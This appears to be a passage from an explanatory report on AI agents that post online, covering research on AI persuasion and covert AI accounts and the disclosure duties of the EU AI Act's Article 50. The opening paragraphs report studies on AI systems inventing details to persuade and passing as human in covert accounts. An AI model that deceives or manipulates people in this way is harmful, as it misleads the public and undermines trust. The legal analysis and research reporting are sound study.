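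This weakens the safeguard mentioned earlier, that inventing details can lose its advantage once about 9% of readers notice. Among these participants, the share who noticed may have been lower. However, they were in a private conversation, while readers of a public post can see other people's corrections.

It is less clear how well people recognise an agent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and did not ask them to guess. But when the AI had to reply slowly and in short messages, ratings of how human it seemed rose by 7.5 points, while its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points. Somebody who runs a covert account would therefore lose some persuasive power by making it seem more human in this way. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, so a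 covert account may not need an elaborate disguise.

Labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them less persuasive, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. Labels could still help people decide what to read, or help platforms measure how much of a debate comes from machines.

Readers of Moltbook mistook people's words for those of agents. Suspicion of AI can also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may accuse real users of being bots to discredit them, and that some manipulators may welcome being exposed because it makes people doubt what they read.

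### What the law requires agents to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. Three of its four duties are relevant to agents that post, and the fourth covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by physical traits.

| Duty | Who must comply | When it applies |
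|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | From 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content | Provider | From 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | Deployer | From 2 August 2026 |

Amendments that took effect on July 27 set the later date for marking, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the amendments did not delay the other disclosure duties.

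A private owner who runs an agent as a hobby is mostly exempt from the deployer's duty. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission says this can cover even someone who makes a deepfake and shares it on social media, although an activity that brings economic benefit may lose the exemption. An owner who uses an agent to promote a token would therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption than one who lets it chat about philosophy. The law firm William Fry reports guidance that the exemption should be read narrowly.

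Even a professional deployer doesn't have to label every post. The duty for text covers only AI writing published to inform people about matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains. It usually wouldn't cover a company's agent that posts advertisements.

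The provider's duties are more likely to apply to a private owner's agent. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission said that an agent must identify itself to other people it interacts with as well as to its owner, according to National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026). A note in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The Commission published its final guidelines in July.

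The Act's exemption for open-source systems excludes those covered by Article 50, so the developers of software like OpenClaw could be responsible for disclosure. Some owners could be too, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service, and the exemption for personal use mentions only deployers. Someone who builds an agent and runs it under their own name might therefore count as its provider. This is one reading of the text, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

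The duty of AI agents to identify themselves applies much more clearly to an agent that replies to people on X than to one on Moltbook. AKOS lists direct communication with a person as one of the conditions, and Moltbook's agents mainly address each other while people watch. Moltbook itself may have no duty to label the agents' posts. William Fry reports that a service that only passes on other people's AI content is not a deployer, although the guidelines encourage it to keep any existing labels.

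Article 50 also doesn't cover posts that people write and publish under an agent's name, since the text isn't AI-generated. Many of the posts that probably misled people about Moltbook in its first week were of this kind.
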